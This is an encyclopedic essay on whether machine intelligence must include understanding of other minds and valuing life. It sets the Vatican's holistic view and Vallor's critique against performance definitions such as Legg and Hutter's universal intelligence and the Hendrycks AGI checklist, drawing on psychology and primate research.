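# Whether machine intelligence must include awareness of other minds and of the value of life

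## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people use intelligence for, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or planning a route. Researchers mostly judge a machine by the problems it solves. People also use the word "intelligence" in a wider sense in philosophy, religion and ordinary talk about who is wise or foolish. In this sense, a person or machine that cannot understand that other people have minds, or what is lost when one of them dies, lacks part of intelligence.

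### The two positions

The necessity claim is that a machine without awareness of other minds and of the value of life is not intelligent, or not fully so. The strongest version runs roughly like this. To be intelligent is to grasp reality, and right answers are only a sign of that. Other people, and the fact that each of them can die, make up a large part of reality. A machine that registers none of this, or registers it with complete indifference, has failed to understand something, and solving more problems of other kinds does not make up for it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI and human intelligence, comes close to this version. It treats intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, which people exercise in relationships and which opens them to truth and goodness. It concludes that the word "intelligence" can mislead when people apply it to machines.

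The separability objection holds that awareness of other minds and of the value of life is a different property from the capacity to solve problems, and that either can exist without the other. Solving a problem means finding the actions that bring about some outcome. Facts about other minds help with that whatever the outcome is, but caring about other minds means preferring some outcomes to others. So a machine could have all the facts and all the skill and still aim at nothing that is good for anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises this point, holding that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Conversely, a woman with a severe intellectual disability may solve few problems and love her family dearly.

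In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor recounts an exchange with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a machine learning conference in September 2023. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster. Bengio's published definition of superhuman AI mentions only outperforming people at a vast array of tasks. But Vallor says he answered by asking whether she did not think her own brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine could not perform any computation that a brain performs.

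That answer differs from the separability objection. Someone could give it and still agree with Vallor that intelligence includes empathy, but think that a machine may one day have empathy too. The necessity claim is about what intelligence requires, and it leaves open whether machines can meet the requirement.

### Language models and reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence comes from two overlapping kinds of AI system. The first is the language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In training, the program receives a stretch of text with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections in the program's network to make the piece that came next more probable. After an enormous number of adjustments, the program can continue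 almost any text, including a question whose natural continuation is an answer. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. People disagree about what this training produces. According to Nautilus, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compares it to bringing up a precocious child and thinks the systems acquire some sense of what words mean. Vallor sees only a mathematical generator of expected language patterns.

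Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an "agent", by reward. At each step the agent receives information about its situation, picks one of the available actions, and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials, the training makes the agent more likely to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward over time. Developers use the method for game-playing programs and robots, and in the later stages of training language models.

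*On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras, 2022) gives the example of a negotiating agent that takes in the other party's latest sentence, word choice and mood, and picks the phrase that will win. The other person's mood is only an input. The agent's goal depends on the reward, and a developer could reward a fair deal or a ruinous one without changing the learning procedure.

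### Four capacities in one phrase

"Perceiving others and recognising the value of life" sounds like one accomplishment, but it covers at least four.

Awareness of other minds can mean the ability to model them. Psychologists call this theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and to predict behaviour from them. For machines, *AI Awareness* (2025) uses the term "social awareness" to mean perceiving and reasoning about the presence, internal states and possible intentions of other agents, human or artificial. Modelling other minds includes cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another being feels or needs.

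Caring about those minds is different from understanding them. Part of caring is affective empathy, which means being moved by what another being feels or needs. *Convergent Neural Correlates of Empathy and Anxiety During Socioemotional Processing* contrasts this ("I feel what you feel") with understanding ("I understand what you feel"). Affective empathy is probably not the whole of caring, though, since a nurse who shares none of a patient's dread may still work all night for him. Caring can also be about things other than people. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) uses "care" to mean that anything matters to someone at all, and stresses that care in this sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations too. The necessity claim concerns a narrower kind of caring, in which how things go for another being matters to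 the agent for that being's sake.

Understanding death includes knowing that it comes to every living thing and that nobody returns from it. A life-insurance statistician knows these facts. Valuing life means treating its loss as bad and as a reason to act. A legislator can do that when she votes for safer roads, without picturing or feeling for anyone in particular.

Some would deny that understanding death can be cleanly separated from valuing life. In *Can machines be people*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people's concepts of life and death are bound up with a sense of each life's unique value, with grief being a fitting response to death, and with the possibility of remorse. If he is right, a being to which grief and remorse made no sense would have at most a concept of bodies ceasing to work. That concept would still support many correct predictions, so defenders of the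 separability objection can accept Sparrow's point about the full concept and keep their objection.

Suppose a skilled swindler finds a widower's telephone number through his wife's obituary. Within a minute of calling, he has heard that the man is lonely, ashamed of not understanding the household accounts, and likely to trust a caller who seems embarrassed on his behalf. The swindler sounds embarrassed so that the widower will believe the caller wishes to spare his feelings. He has deliberately planted a belief about someone else's wish. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes theory of mind in terms of this kind of layering and lists manipulation and deceit among its uses, along with cooperation. It also holds that treating others as persons requires understanding them as persons. The swindler's case is consistent with that claim, but it shows that understanding others as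 persons does not obviously lead to treating them as persons. He also knows what death is and what the widower has lost, since his plan depends on that knowledge.

In the Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom counts cognitive empathy as a form of intelligence and calls it amoral, because successful con men and torturers have it, as do people who want to improve the world. Brain research gives him some support. According to *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, cognitive and affective empathy depend on partly distinct brain networks, and either can suffer damage while the other survives. *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations* likewise treats the two as only partially separable and constantly interacting.

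A defender of the necessity claim might answer that the swindler has stopped seeing his victim as human. Philosophy Talk's *The Psychology of Cruelty*, a radio discussion with Bloom as guest, considers a similar idea. One host suggests that cruel people begin to dehumanise their victims. The other replies that a cruel act generally aims at an emotional reaction, so the person committing it recognises the victim's humanity and exploits it. This reply fits the telephone call, because the trick works only on somebody who grieves.

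A better answer for the defender is that the swindler may have learned to read faces and voices as a child, by caring about the people who looked after him. The example shows that an adult can tell what others think and feel without caring about them, but not that anything could learn to do so without ever having cared.

### Three senses of "necessary"

"Necessary" has at least three senses in this debate, and evidence that settles the question in one sense can be irrelevant in another. The swindler's childhood, for example, matters in only one of them.

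Awareness of others might be part of what the word "intelligence" means, just as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. The Vatican's argument is mainly of this kind. Such a claim has to be judged by how people use the word, how well a proposed definition handles clear cases, and what the concept is for, and no experiment on a machine could settle it. Clear cases count somewhat against the claim that intelligence requires awareness of others, because most people would readily call a swindler clever, though fewer would call him wise.

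Vallor's case rests more on the purpose of the concept of intelligence. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and she objects that this removes from intelligence everything without a market price. Her objection is a reason to take definitions seriously, but it does not show that the wider definition is correct, since a person could value compassion as highly as she does without considering it part of intelligence.

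Alternatively, awareness might be required for performing well only on some class of problems, which could include teaching a frightened child to swim but not playing chess. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes an ambitious claim of this type in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He separates reckoning, the manipulation of input representations, from judgment, which involves holding those representations accountable to the world. If his coffee cup appeared to leap two inches into the air, he would suspect a blink, a jostled desk or an earthquake rather than believe his eyes. Smith argues that such judgment needs a system that has something at stake and cares whether it is right. He predicts that without it, more data, faster processors and better algorithms will not take machine learning to general intelligence. He also observes that adults do not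 leave childcare to children, because following every instruction may lead a child to catastrophe.

Claims about performance can be tested. Researchers can compare systems on problems their instructions don't cover, or try to prove that any agent that does well on a given class of problems must contain a model of other agents. A single system that succeeds without the supposed requirement refutes the claim for that class, but it is hard to show independently that a system lacks the requirement. If failure is the only sign that a machine does not care, no result could count against Smith's prediction, and it becomes a claim about what a word means. Smith does seem to move between prediction and definition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his view that "genuine" intelligence requires commitment to the world as world, which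 sounds more like a definition than a forecast. By caring, Smith also means primarily caring about truth, which a recluse devoted to number theory could do.

The remaining sense is that a system needs awareness of others to develop or learn intelligence, whatever the finished system is like. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) defend a thesis of this sort in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*. They define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its best state, care as concern to close such gaps, and intelligence as how capable the agent is of finding and pursuing ways to close them. On this view, more sophisticated agents can care about things more distant in space and time. A bacterium manages the sugar concentration around it, a dog cannot care about something a hundred miles away and two months ahead, and a human being can work towards goals beyond her own lifespan. When an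 agent begins to sense the stress of others and treat it as its own to relieve, the range of what it cares about necessarily grows, and so does its intelligence.

Even if all of that is right, it makes concern for others one way to extend an agent's reach, while the necessity claim requires it to be the only way. An agent trying to cover a desert with mirrors over a thousand years would also have enormous reach, without concern for anybody.

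Evidence on development would come from how children and social animals learn, from simulated evolution, and from training similar systems with and without other agents. Language models were not raised by parents, but they are not a clear counterexample because their training text comes from people who grew up in families, quarreled and mourned. A model that reasons well about grief may have learned to do so from those people's experience.

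### Why consciousness is a further question

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as what red looks like to someone who sees it. Cardinal Czerny (2026), in remarks on the Church document *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls consciousness in advanced AI a related and much debated question, and "related" seems right. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras argue that phenomenal consciousness is independent of computational intelligence, which they define as the range of computational problems a system can solve. Some patients in a coma may be conscious though they would score zero on any test. They also take an example from a novel, in which a crowd of people pass signals like the transistors of a computer. The crowd could run any program, but Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras doubt that it would feel anything as a whole.

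They also offer a proof from information theory, but it does not work. They assume that every human being is conscious and that no current AI system is, so within each group a test score gives no information about consciousness. But if machines score far above people, then across both groups a high score is strong evidence, on these assumptions, that the system feels nothing. A more modest conceptual point still holds, which is that describing a system as solving problems, even problems about other people's feelings, does not imply that it feels anything.

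The point also holds for indifference, since the swindler is fully conscious. Consciousness matters most for affective empathy, if being moved by another's pain requires feeling something. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras think empathy does require feeling, and the Vatican denies on similar grounds that any AI application can genuinely experience empathy. The definition of cognitive empathy doesn't require feeling, and neither does Doctor and colleagues' definition of care, which they apply to organisms as simple as bacteria.

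## What counts as intelligence

Whether intelligence includes awareness of other minds depends on the definition. AI researchers have mostly defined intelligence by success at tasks, psychologists by the abilities their tests measure, and the Catholic Church by how a whole person engages with reality.

### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

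$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, also based on the history so far. The agent's goal is to collect reward, so the rewards in each environment define the task. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward that π would collect in μ on average.

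The complexity of the environment, *K*(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. This is a version of Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum (Σ) of its weighted results over all environments.

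Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment, but rough comparisons are possible. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly, has the highest possible score.

To see where other minds matter, suppose only three environments exist, each with a maximum reward of 1. In the first, adapted from Legg and Hutter's example, a machine tosses two fair coins and the agent earns reward by guessing the number of heads. In the second, a girl hides a coin in whichever hand she thinks the agent won't choose, and the agent earns reward by finding it. In the third, the agent earns reward by sorting cards while a man in the same room weeps for his dead wife, and his feelings don't affect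 the reward.

Three agents take the test. The modeller works out what other people think. The guesser picks a hand at random without doing this. The comforter is as good as the modeller at working out what people think, but stops sorting to console the man. All the numbers are invented, and real environments would have far longer programs.

| Environment | Bits | Weight | Modeller | Guesser | Comforter |
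|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden coin | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cards | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.2875** | **0.2375** | **0.275** |

The modeller scores 0.05 higher than the guesser, entirely because of the hidden coin, where reward depends on what the girl thinks. There is far more to understand about the weeping man, but understanding him earns no reward. The comforter scores lower than the modeller because it gives up reward for his sake.

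That result does not depend on how the third environment gives rewards. *E* contains every computable way of giving rewards, so it contains both an environment that rewards the agent for consoling the man and one that rewards it for his distress, and the program for the second need be only slightly longer. An agent that consoles him in both will do well in one and badly in the other, while an agent that finds out what earns reward will do well in both. Under this definition, caring about someone for his own sake is unnecessary for a high score and even a handicap. The same is true of any other aim that an agent will not give up for reward.

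Legg and Hutter had already answered the objection that their formula leaves out emotion, love and the soul. They say such things matter to them only if they measurably affect performance in some environment, but they don't deny that such things exist. Similarly, if understanding improves performance in some environment, Υ partly measures it. This is reasonable given their stated goal of building powerful and flexible machines. But it gives no reason to accept the definition to someone who wants to know what it takes to understand reality, whether or not that understanding is useful.

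Even the advantage of modelling people may be tiny. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. A program specifying one person's memories and habits would be far longer than 100 bits, though a short program might still produce people from simple laws, as physics seems to have done. So an agent that was hopeless with people could probably come close to the maximum score.

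The weight given to social environments depends on the reference machine. On a computer with human minds built in as basic instructions, these environments would have short programs and therefore large weights. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly capable agents. A machine with human minds built in would hardly be simple, but someone who thinks intelligence is mainly for dealing with people might not mind that.

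Neglecting other minds has already caused trouble in practice. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses a prototype test built on similar ideas, in which people usually scored similarly to fairly simple learning programs. This may be because the test gave people no chance to show social intelligence. Its two characters, Good and Evil, left positive and negative rewards as they walked around a small network of cells, but they followed fixed routes and did not react to anyone.

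Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe social intelligence as the ability to perform well among other agents, which must themselves have some intelligence. This is circular, since testers must know how intelligent the other agents are before they can say how hard the test is. One proposed solution is to evolve the other agents. Testers start with very simple agents, let them interact, replace those that get little reward, and use the resulting population for the next round, so that each generation is harder to perform well among. The full procedure looks too laborious to run, but an approximation would reward modelling others far more than the toy case does.

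The test could also reward helping others. In its cooperative version, team members pool all their rewards, so an agent gains when a teammate does. An agent that helps under this rule may look considerate, but it would have the same reason to help if it cared only about its own reward.

Researchers still use the performance definition. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it informally to put human-level AI and superintelligence on one scale in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Legg and Hutter. They also consider the worry that a system with a very high score might be a "solipsistic superintelligence", roughly one that is brilliant alone and bad at cooperating. They argue that in principle it would not be, because all computable tasks include all computable cooperative tasks. But they add in a footnote that developers today mostly measure scores on static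 tasks, and that avoiding such a system is an important problem in practice.

Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. That would have to include teaching, negotiating and consoling the bereaved, so a superintelligence in this sense would need an excellent understanding of other minds. It would need to care about them only if it couldn't do those jobs well without caring.

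### A list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by finding which test scores rise and fall together. It takes ten domains from the theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score.

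Theory of mind is one part of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 2%. In a sample question, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The can has mould inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. To earn the 2%, a system must at least match human accuracy on two sets of such questions, 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other.

A system with no theory of mind and full marks elsewhere would therefore score 98%. The list also includes other social abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues place cognitive empathy under common sense, which is worth another 2% with no partial credit, so a system that lacked both would score 96%. They also say that describing images well requires recognising emotions in faces. Even if the system failed at this and lost all 4% for visual perception, it would still score 92%. In practice it would probably lose more marks, since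 it is hard to follow a film without understanding why the characters act as they do.

Strictly speaking, only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so theory of mind is necessary. But keeping a musical beat and judging simple musical patterns, worth 1% each, are necessary for the same reason, and defenders of the claim that theory of mind is necessary presumably want a better one.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that their weights are the only reasonable ones, and they warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. A defender of the necessity claim could object to the system that scored 98% for the same reason. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, had the opposite profile, with full marks for theory of mind, zero for memory storage and 57% overall.

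No item on the list tests whether a system cares. The example question for cognitive empathy is whether people would typically get angry on learning that someone had burned children for fun. To answer correctly, a system has to predict what other people would feel, a skill that swindlers also use.

### Social ability and general intelligence in people

The list gives social abilities a small place partly because human intelligence tests do, and psychologists disagree about whether the tests are right to do so. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the general factor this pattern suggests *g*. If social and emotional tests followed the pattern closely, it would be odd to say they measure something other than intelligence.

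Emotional intelligence is loosely related to general intelligence. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review of research, reports a meta-analysis in which emotional intelligence correlated at 0.33 with general intelligence, 0.26 with verbal intelligence and 0.27 with nonverbal intelligence. A correlation of 0.33 means that the two scores share about 11% of their variation. The review doesn't make clear whether these figures concern emotional intelligence as a skill or as a personality trait, but it concludes that the skill is more strongly linked to intelligence.

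Whether theory of mind counts as part of intelligence depends heavily on the test used to measure it. *On the (lack of) association between theory of mind and executive functions* covers 81 adults who took Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. Their scores had practically no correlation (0.006) with skill at reading feelings from photographs of eyes, but correlated at 0.387 with understanding stories about what characters think and at 0.100 with understanding stories about physical events. With so few people, each figure could easily be off by 0.2, but the gap between the eyes test and the stories about characters' thoughts is larger than that. Perhaps working out what a character believes takes much the same reasoning as completing a pattern, while reading a face does not.

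*Can only intelligent children do mind reading* (Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues, 2008) tested 105 children aged 8 to 11 on two theory-of-mind tasks and an intelligence test. It found that theory of mind was significantly related to the social part of intelligence but not to general intelligence. In one of the tasks, a container holds something unexpected, such as pencils in a sweet box, and the child says what a newcomer would expect to find in it. Most children can do this by about age five. If nearly all the children in the study passed, it could not have found much of a relation.

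The editorial *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* describes a study of 311 pairs of twins in which people with lower IQs tended to be worse at reading feelings from eyes. The link was weaker when the researchers compared twins within each pair. This suggests that the genes and upbringing twins share affect both abilities, and makes it less likely that a high IQ simply produces skill at reading feelings.

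Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, cite earlier statistical models that attribute differences in theory of mind largely to *g*. But they distinguish two ways of understanding *g*. It may be a real ability that helps cause good performance on all sorts of tests, including those of theory of mind. Or it may be only an index that summarises performance, like a cost-of-living index, whose value depends on which goods statisticians include. If *g* is an index, theory of mind is part of general intelligence if psychologists decide to include it, and they can't determine from the correlations whether they should.

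These findings don't carry over easily to machines, because the correlations describe how abilities vary among people, nearly all of whom have some of each. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning tests, which strongly predict how people do on other mental tasks but may not predict how an AI does. A test of reading emotions in photographs is also weak evidence of what the test-taker wants for the person shown.

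### The Vatican's definition

In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican rejects judging intelligence by results, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican holds that AI can perform tasks but can't think, and argues that such a test covers only particular intellectual tasks and ignores how the machine produces its answers.

The alternative comes from Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reason, which works towards a judgment step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly. In the Vatican's sense of intelligence, an artisan also shows it by seeing a form in raw material that others miss, and a friend by knowing the right thing to say. In its fullest sense, this intelligence includes the ability to savour what is true, good and beautiful, and it has a contemplative side that serves no further purpose.

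Legg and Hutter differ most from the Vatican on whether intelligence must have observable results. They consider whether an agent could be intelligent without pursuing any goal, but set the possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. In the Vatican's view, a woman who sits with a dying friend when nothing more can be done may be using her intelligence to the full, even if she achieves nothing that an outsider could measure.

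Much of the argument is theological. It rests on the premises that God made human beings in his image and gave them intelligence to take in truth, that the soul shares in the light of the divine mind, that the call to communion with others rests on the love within the Trinity, and that the Holy Spirit pours out the love that shapes true intelligence. Someone who rejects these premises can still accept that people learn with and through others, that bodily experience and emotion form their minds, that tact and craftsmanship are kinds of intelligence, and that knowing many facts isn't the same as understanding them.

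The secular premises don't establish the necessity claim. The premise about learning through others concerns how intelligence develops, and a swindler can have tact without caring about others. To show that intelligence requires caring, the argument needs the further premise that anyone who really grasps what is good is drawn to it. The Vatican can support that premise with its view that all truths have their ultimate meaning in God. A secular defender needs other support, such as moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right thereby has some motive or reason to do it.

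One of the Vatican's own quotations makes that premise look harder to defend. Saint Paul writes that if he understands all mysteries but does not have love, he is nothing. He seems to suppose that someone could understand everything and love nobody, and he thinks such a person worthless but doesn't call him ignorant. A defender might reply that Paul is exaggerating, or that he means a more limited kind of understanding than the Vatican does.

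The Vatican's position also differs from the necessity claim because it holds that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature, whether people exercise it well or poorly. So the swindler has intelligence and misuses it, while a machine that treated everyone with concern might still lack it, because it has no body and no life of its own to learn from. The deciding criterion is being an embodied person, and awareness of others is part of what such a person's intelligence is for. The Vatican does leave a little room for future machines by writing that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships.

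The Vatican also says that AI remains confined to a logical-mathematical framework. But Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics. If the same is true of brains, a program could in principle reproduce whatever a brain does, even within that framework. The Vatican can answer that reproducing what a brain does is different from having the faculty of intelligence, but its case then rests on its view of body and soul rather than on the limits of mathematics.

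Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, a more authoritative kind of document, to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on industrial labour. The date suggests that he sees AI as a question about how people live and work together, as well as about what a mind is.

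### Whether the dispute is only about a word

With definitions this far apart, the two sides may be using one word for two things. A good way to check is to replace "intelligence" with two terms. "Competence" here means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and "wisdom" means recognising others as minds, treating their lives as valuable and judging well how to act on that. Aristotle drew a similar distinction between cleverness, which can serve any aim, and practical wisdom, which requires good aims.

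Much of the disagreement disappears if competence and wisdom are treated as separate things. Legg and Hutter have no reason to deny that a machine could be competent without being wise. The Vatican says that AI already performs specific tasks with incredible speed, so it has no reason to deny this either, at least for those tasks. Nobody then needs to ask whether such a machine is "really" intelligent, because that was a question about the word.

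People who accept both definitions can still disagree about whether a machine's competence can keep growing without wisdom, or whether at some point the machine must understand people, or even care about them, to improve further. That is a question for proofs and experiments. The same people can also disagree about whether a machine could ever be wise.

The hardest disagreement is about a machine that understands people but is indifferent to whether they live. Such a machine might know everything about a fisherman who has drowned, including exactly what his daughters feel, and correctly predict what each of them will do, yet regard his death as no worse than the loss of his net. Defenders of the necessity claim think the machine has missed something about the world, while defenders of the separability objection think it has missed nothing and merely wants different things. Changing the terminology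 does not settle this, because they disagree about whether the value of a life is something one can fail to know.

The word also matters for a practical reason. The Vatican says that how people define intelligence inevitably shapes how they understand the relation between human thought and AI. It offers little evidence for this, but the idea is plausible. Suppose a hospital buys a system to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, and the seller describes it as more intelligent than any doctor. Very able doctors nearly always know that a death is terrible, so the managers may assume the system knows this too. If the seller had called it "more competent at predicting survival", the managers would have been more likely to ask what else the decision requires.

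This is a good argument for careful labels, but it doesn't show that the necessity claim is true. Withholding the label can also mislead. People who hear that a machine isn't really intelligent may conclude that it can't outwit them, which is a bad mistake to make about a highly competent machine that cares about nobody. A profile of separate abilities, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would avoid both mistakes better than either use of the word, if it also recorded what the system treats as worth protecting.

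## Whether solving problems requires a model of other minds

Even someone who defines intelligence as competence might think that a machine can't become very competent without understanding other minds. The functional argument for this runs as follows:

1. A general intelligence has to do well in environments that contain other agents.
2. To do well there, it has to predict what those agents will do.
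3. What they do depends on what they believe, and some of their beliefs are false.
4. So a general intelligence has to represent what other agents believe.

The claim that solving problems requires a model of other minds is about performance, so researchers can test it. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that intelligence must include awareness of the value of life, because a burglar who places no value on a guard's life still needs to predict what the guard will do.

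The first premise is hard to deny if the word "general" means anything, although Legg and Hutter's formula may give very little weight to environments with people in them. The second premise is too strong. In the hidden-coin game, the guesser earned half the possible reward without predicting anyone, so ignoring other minds can be safe. It still wastes opportunities, since the modeller earned far more.

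### The guard and the moved prize

The step from the third premise to the conclusion is easiest to check with a numerical example. A guard sees a prize go into one of two boxes and leaves the room. In 40% of rounds, someone moves the prize to the other box while the guard is out. He then returns and stands at the box he believes holds the prize.

Two programs try to predict where the guard will stand. One tracks the prize and predicts that he will stand beside it, so it is right only in the 60% of rounds in which nobody moved the prize. The other tracks what the guard saw and is always right. A thief who can only open an unguarded box would never find an opportunity using the first program, but would find one in 40 out of 100 rounds using the second.

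The second program's advantage comes entirely from the guard's false beliefs. If someone moves the prize without the guard seeing in a fraction *m* of rounds, the first program is right in the remaining 1 − *m*. When *m* is zero, the two programs do equally well, so training only among well-informed people would not reward a program for distinguishing what is true from what they believe.

A sceptic could say that the second program doesn't represent beliefs either, and just follows the rule that the guard goes wherever the prize was when he last looked. To distinguish following this rule from representing beliefs, suppose that a colleague informs the guard of a quarter of the secret moves, or 10 rounds in 100.

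| What the program tracks | Nobody tells the guard | A colleague tells him of a quarter of the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prize is | 60% | 70% |
| What the guard saw | 100% | 90% |
| What the guard believes | 100% | 100% |

The sceptic can add a rule about colleagues and another for when the guard notices footprints in the dust, but the number of rules grows quickly. If the guard has five ways of finding out where the prize is and four things he might do about it, linking each way to each action takes 20 rules. A program with a single internal variable for where the guard thinks the prize is needs only nine, five to set the variable and four to use it. The primatologist Andrew Whiten made a similar argument about apes in the 1990s. The argument shows that representing beliefs reduces the number of rules needed, but not that it is necessary, since a machine with enough memory could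 store all 20.

A mathematical result also comes close to the argument's conclusion. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes a method for extracting the model by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does. Suppose the agent can aim either for an outcome that requires the guard to go left at most 30 times in 100 rounds or for one that requires him to go left more often. Its choice shows which it treats as more likely, and an observer can vary the threshold until the choice flips.

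The extracted model's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*, where *n* measures how much planning the goals require. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything, which matters here because nobody can observe a belief directly. It also shows that even an agent able to achieve fewer goals contains enough information for a model whose error shrinks like (log *n*)/*n*. Going from *n* = 100 to *n* = 10,000 cuts the first bound tenfold and the second fiftyfold.

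So an agent that achieves enough goals that depend on the guard must have the information needed to predict him. The theorem doesn't show that the agent has a separate variable for his beliefs, because that information could be spread across thousands of rules. And an agent in a world with no other agents could satisfy the theorem while knowing nothing about minds.

### Whether social life made primates intelligent

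Some psychologists think that primates became intelligent mainly because they had to deal with one another. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) was puzzled that apes reason impressively in laboratories, because he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of inference on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying older animals, so few need to invent anything.

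Humphrey argued that the hard problems animals face come from dealing with other animals, a view now called the social intelligence hypothesis. His example was Robinson Crusoe, whose life on the island became difficult when Man Friday arrived. He compared social life to chess, where each move can provoke several different replies, so a player has to think many possibilities through in advance. On this account, animals that outwit their neighbours leave more offspring, so the next generation has neighbours that are harder to outwit.

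Humphrey thought the comparison with chess was misleading in one respect. Chess players only want to win, but sympathy makes social animals less selfish. By sympathy he meant a tendency to adopt a partner's goals, to some extent, as one's own. He thought it was probably an adaptation too. If he was right, understanding others and caring about them evolved together in primates, though that doesn't show that either requires the other. He also thought that social thinking leads people to make mistakes on other problems. For example, a gambler who keeps betting on red because red keeps losing is treating the roulette wheel like a person who will eventually give in.

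In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested their proposal that humans differ from other apes in having an early talent for learning from and communicating with others, which children then use to acquire everything else, including mathematics. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about space, quantities and causes, and six were social.

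| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Following a reward as it changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
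| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

If humans had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. But much of the social gap comes from the copying task, which had only three trials per participant. Without that task, the gap between children and chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The experimenters were also human, although Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made no significant difference. None of the tasks required an animal to predict what someone with a false belief would do, so they did not test the skill that the guard example requires.

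Herrmann and colleagues mention another explanation, that humans may be distinctive in their grasp of hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are only one kind. The children also beat the apes on three physical tasks that involved working out a cause, such as telling from a noise where a reward was. If this explanation is right, a machine that was excellent at inferring hidden causes might come to understand minds without any special social talent.

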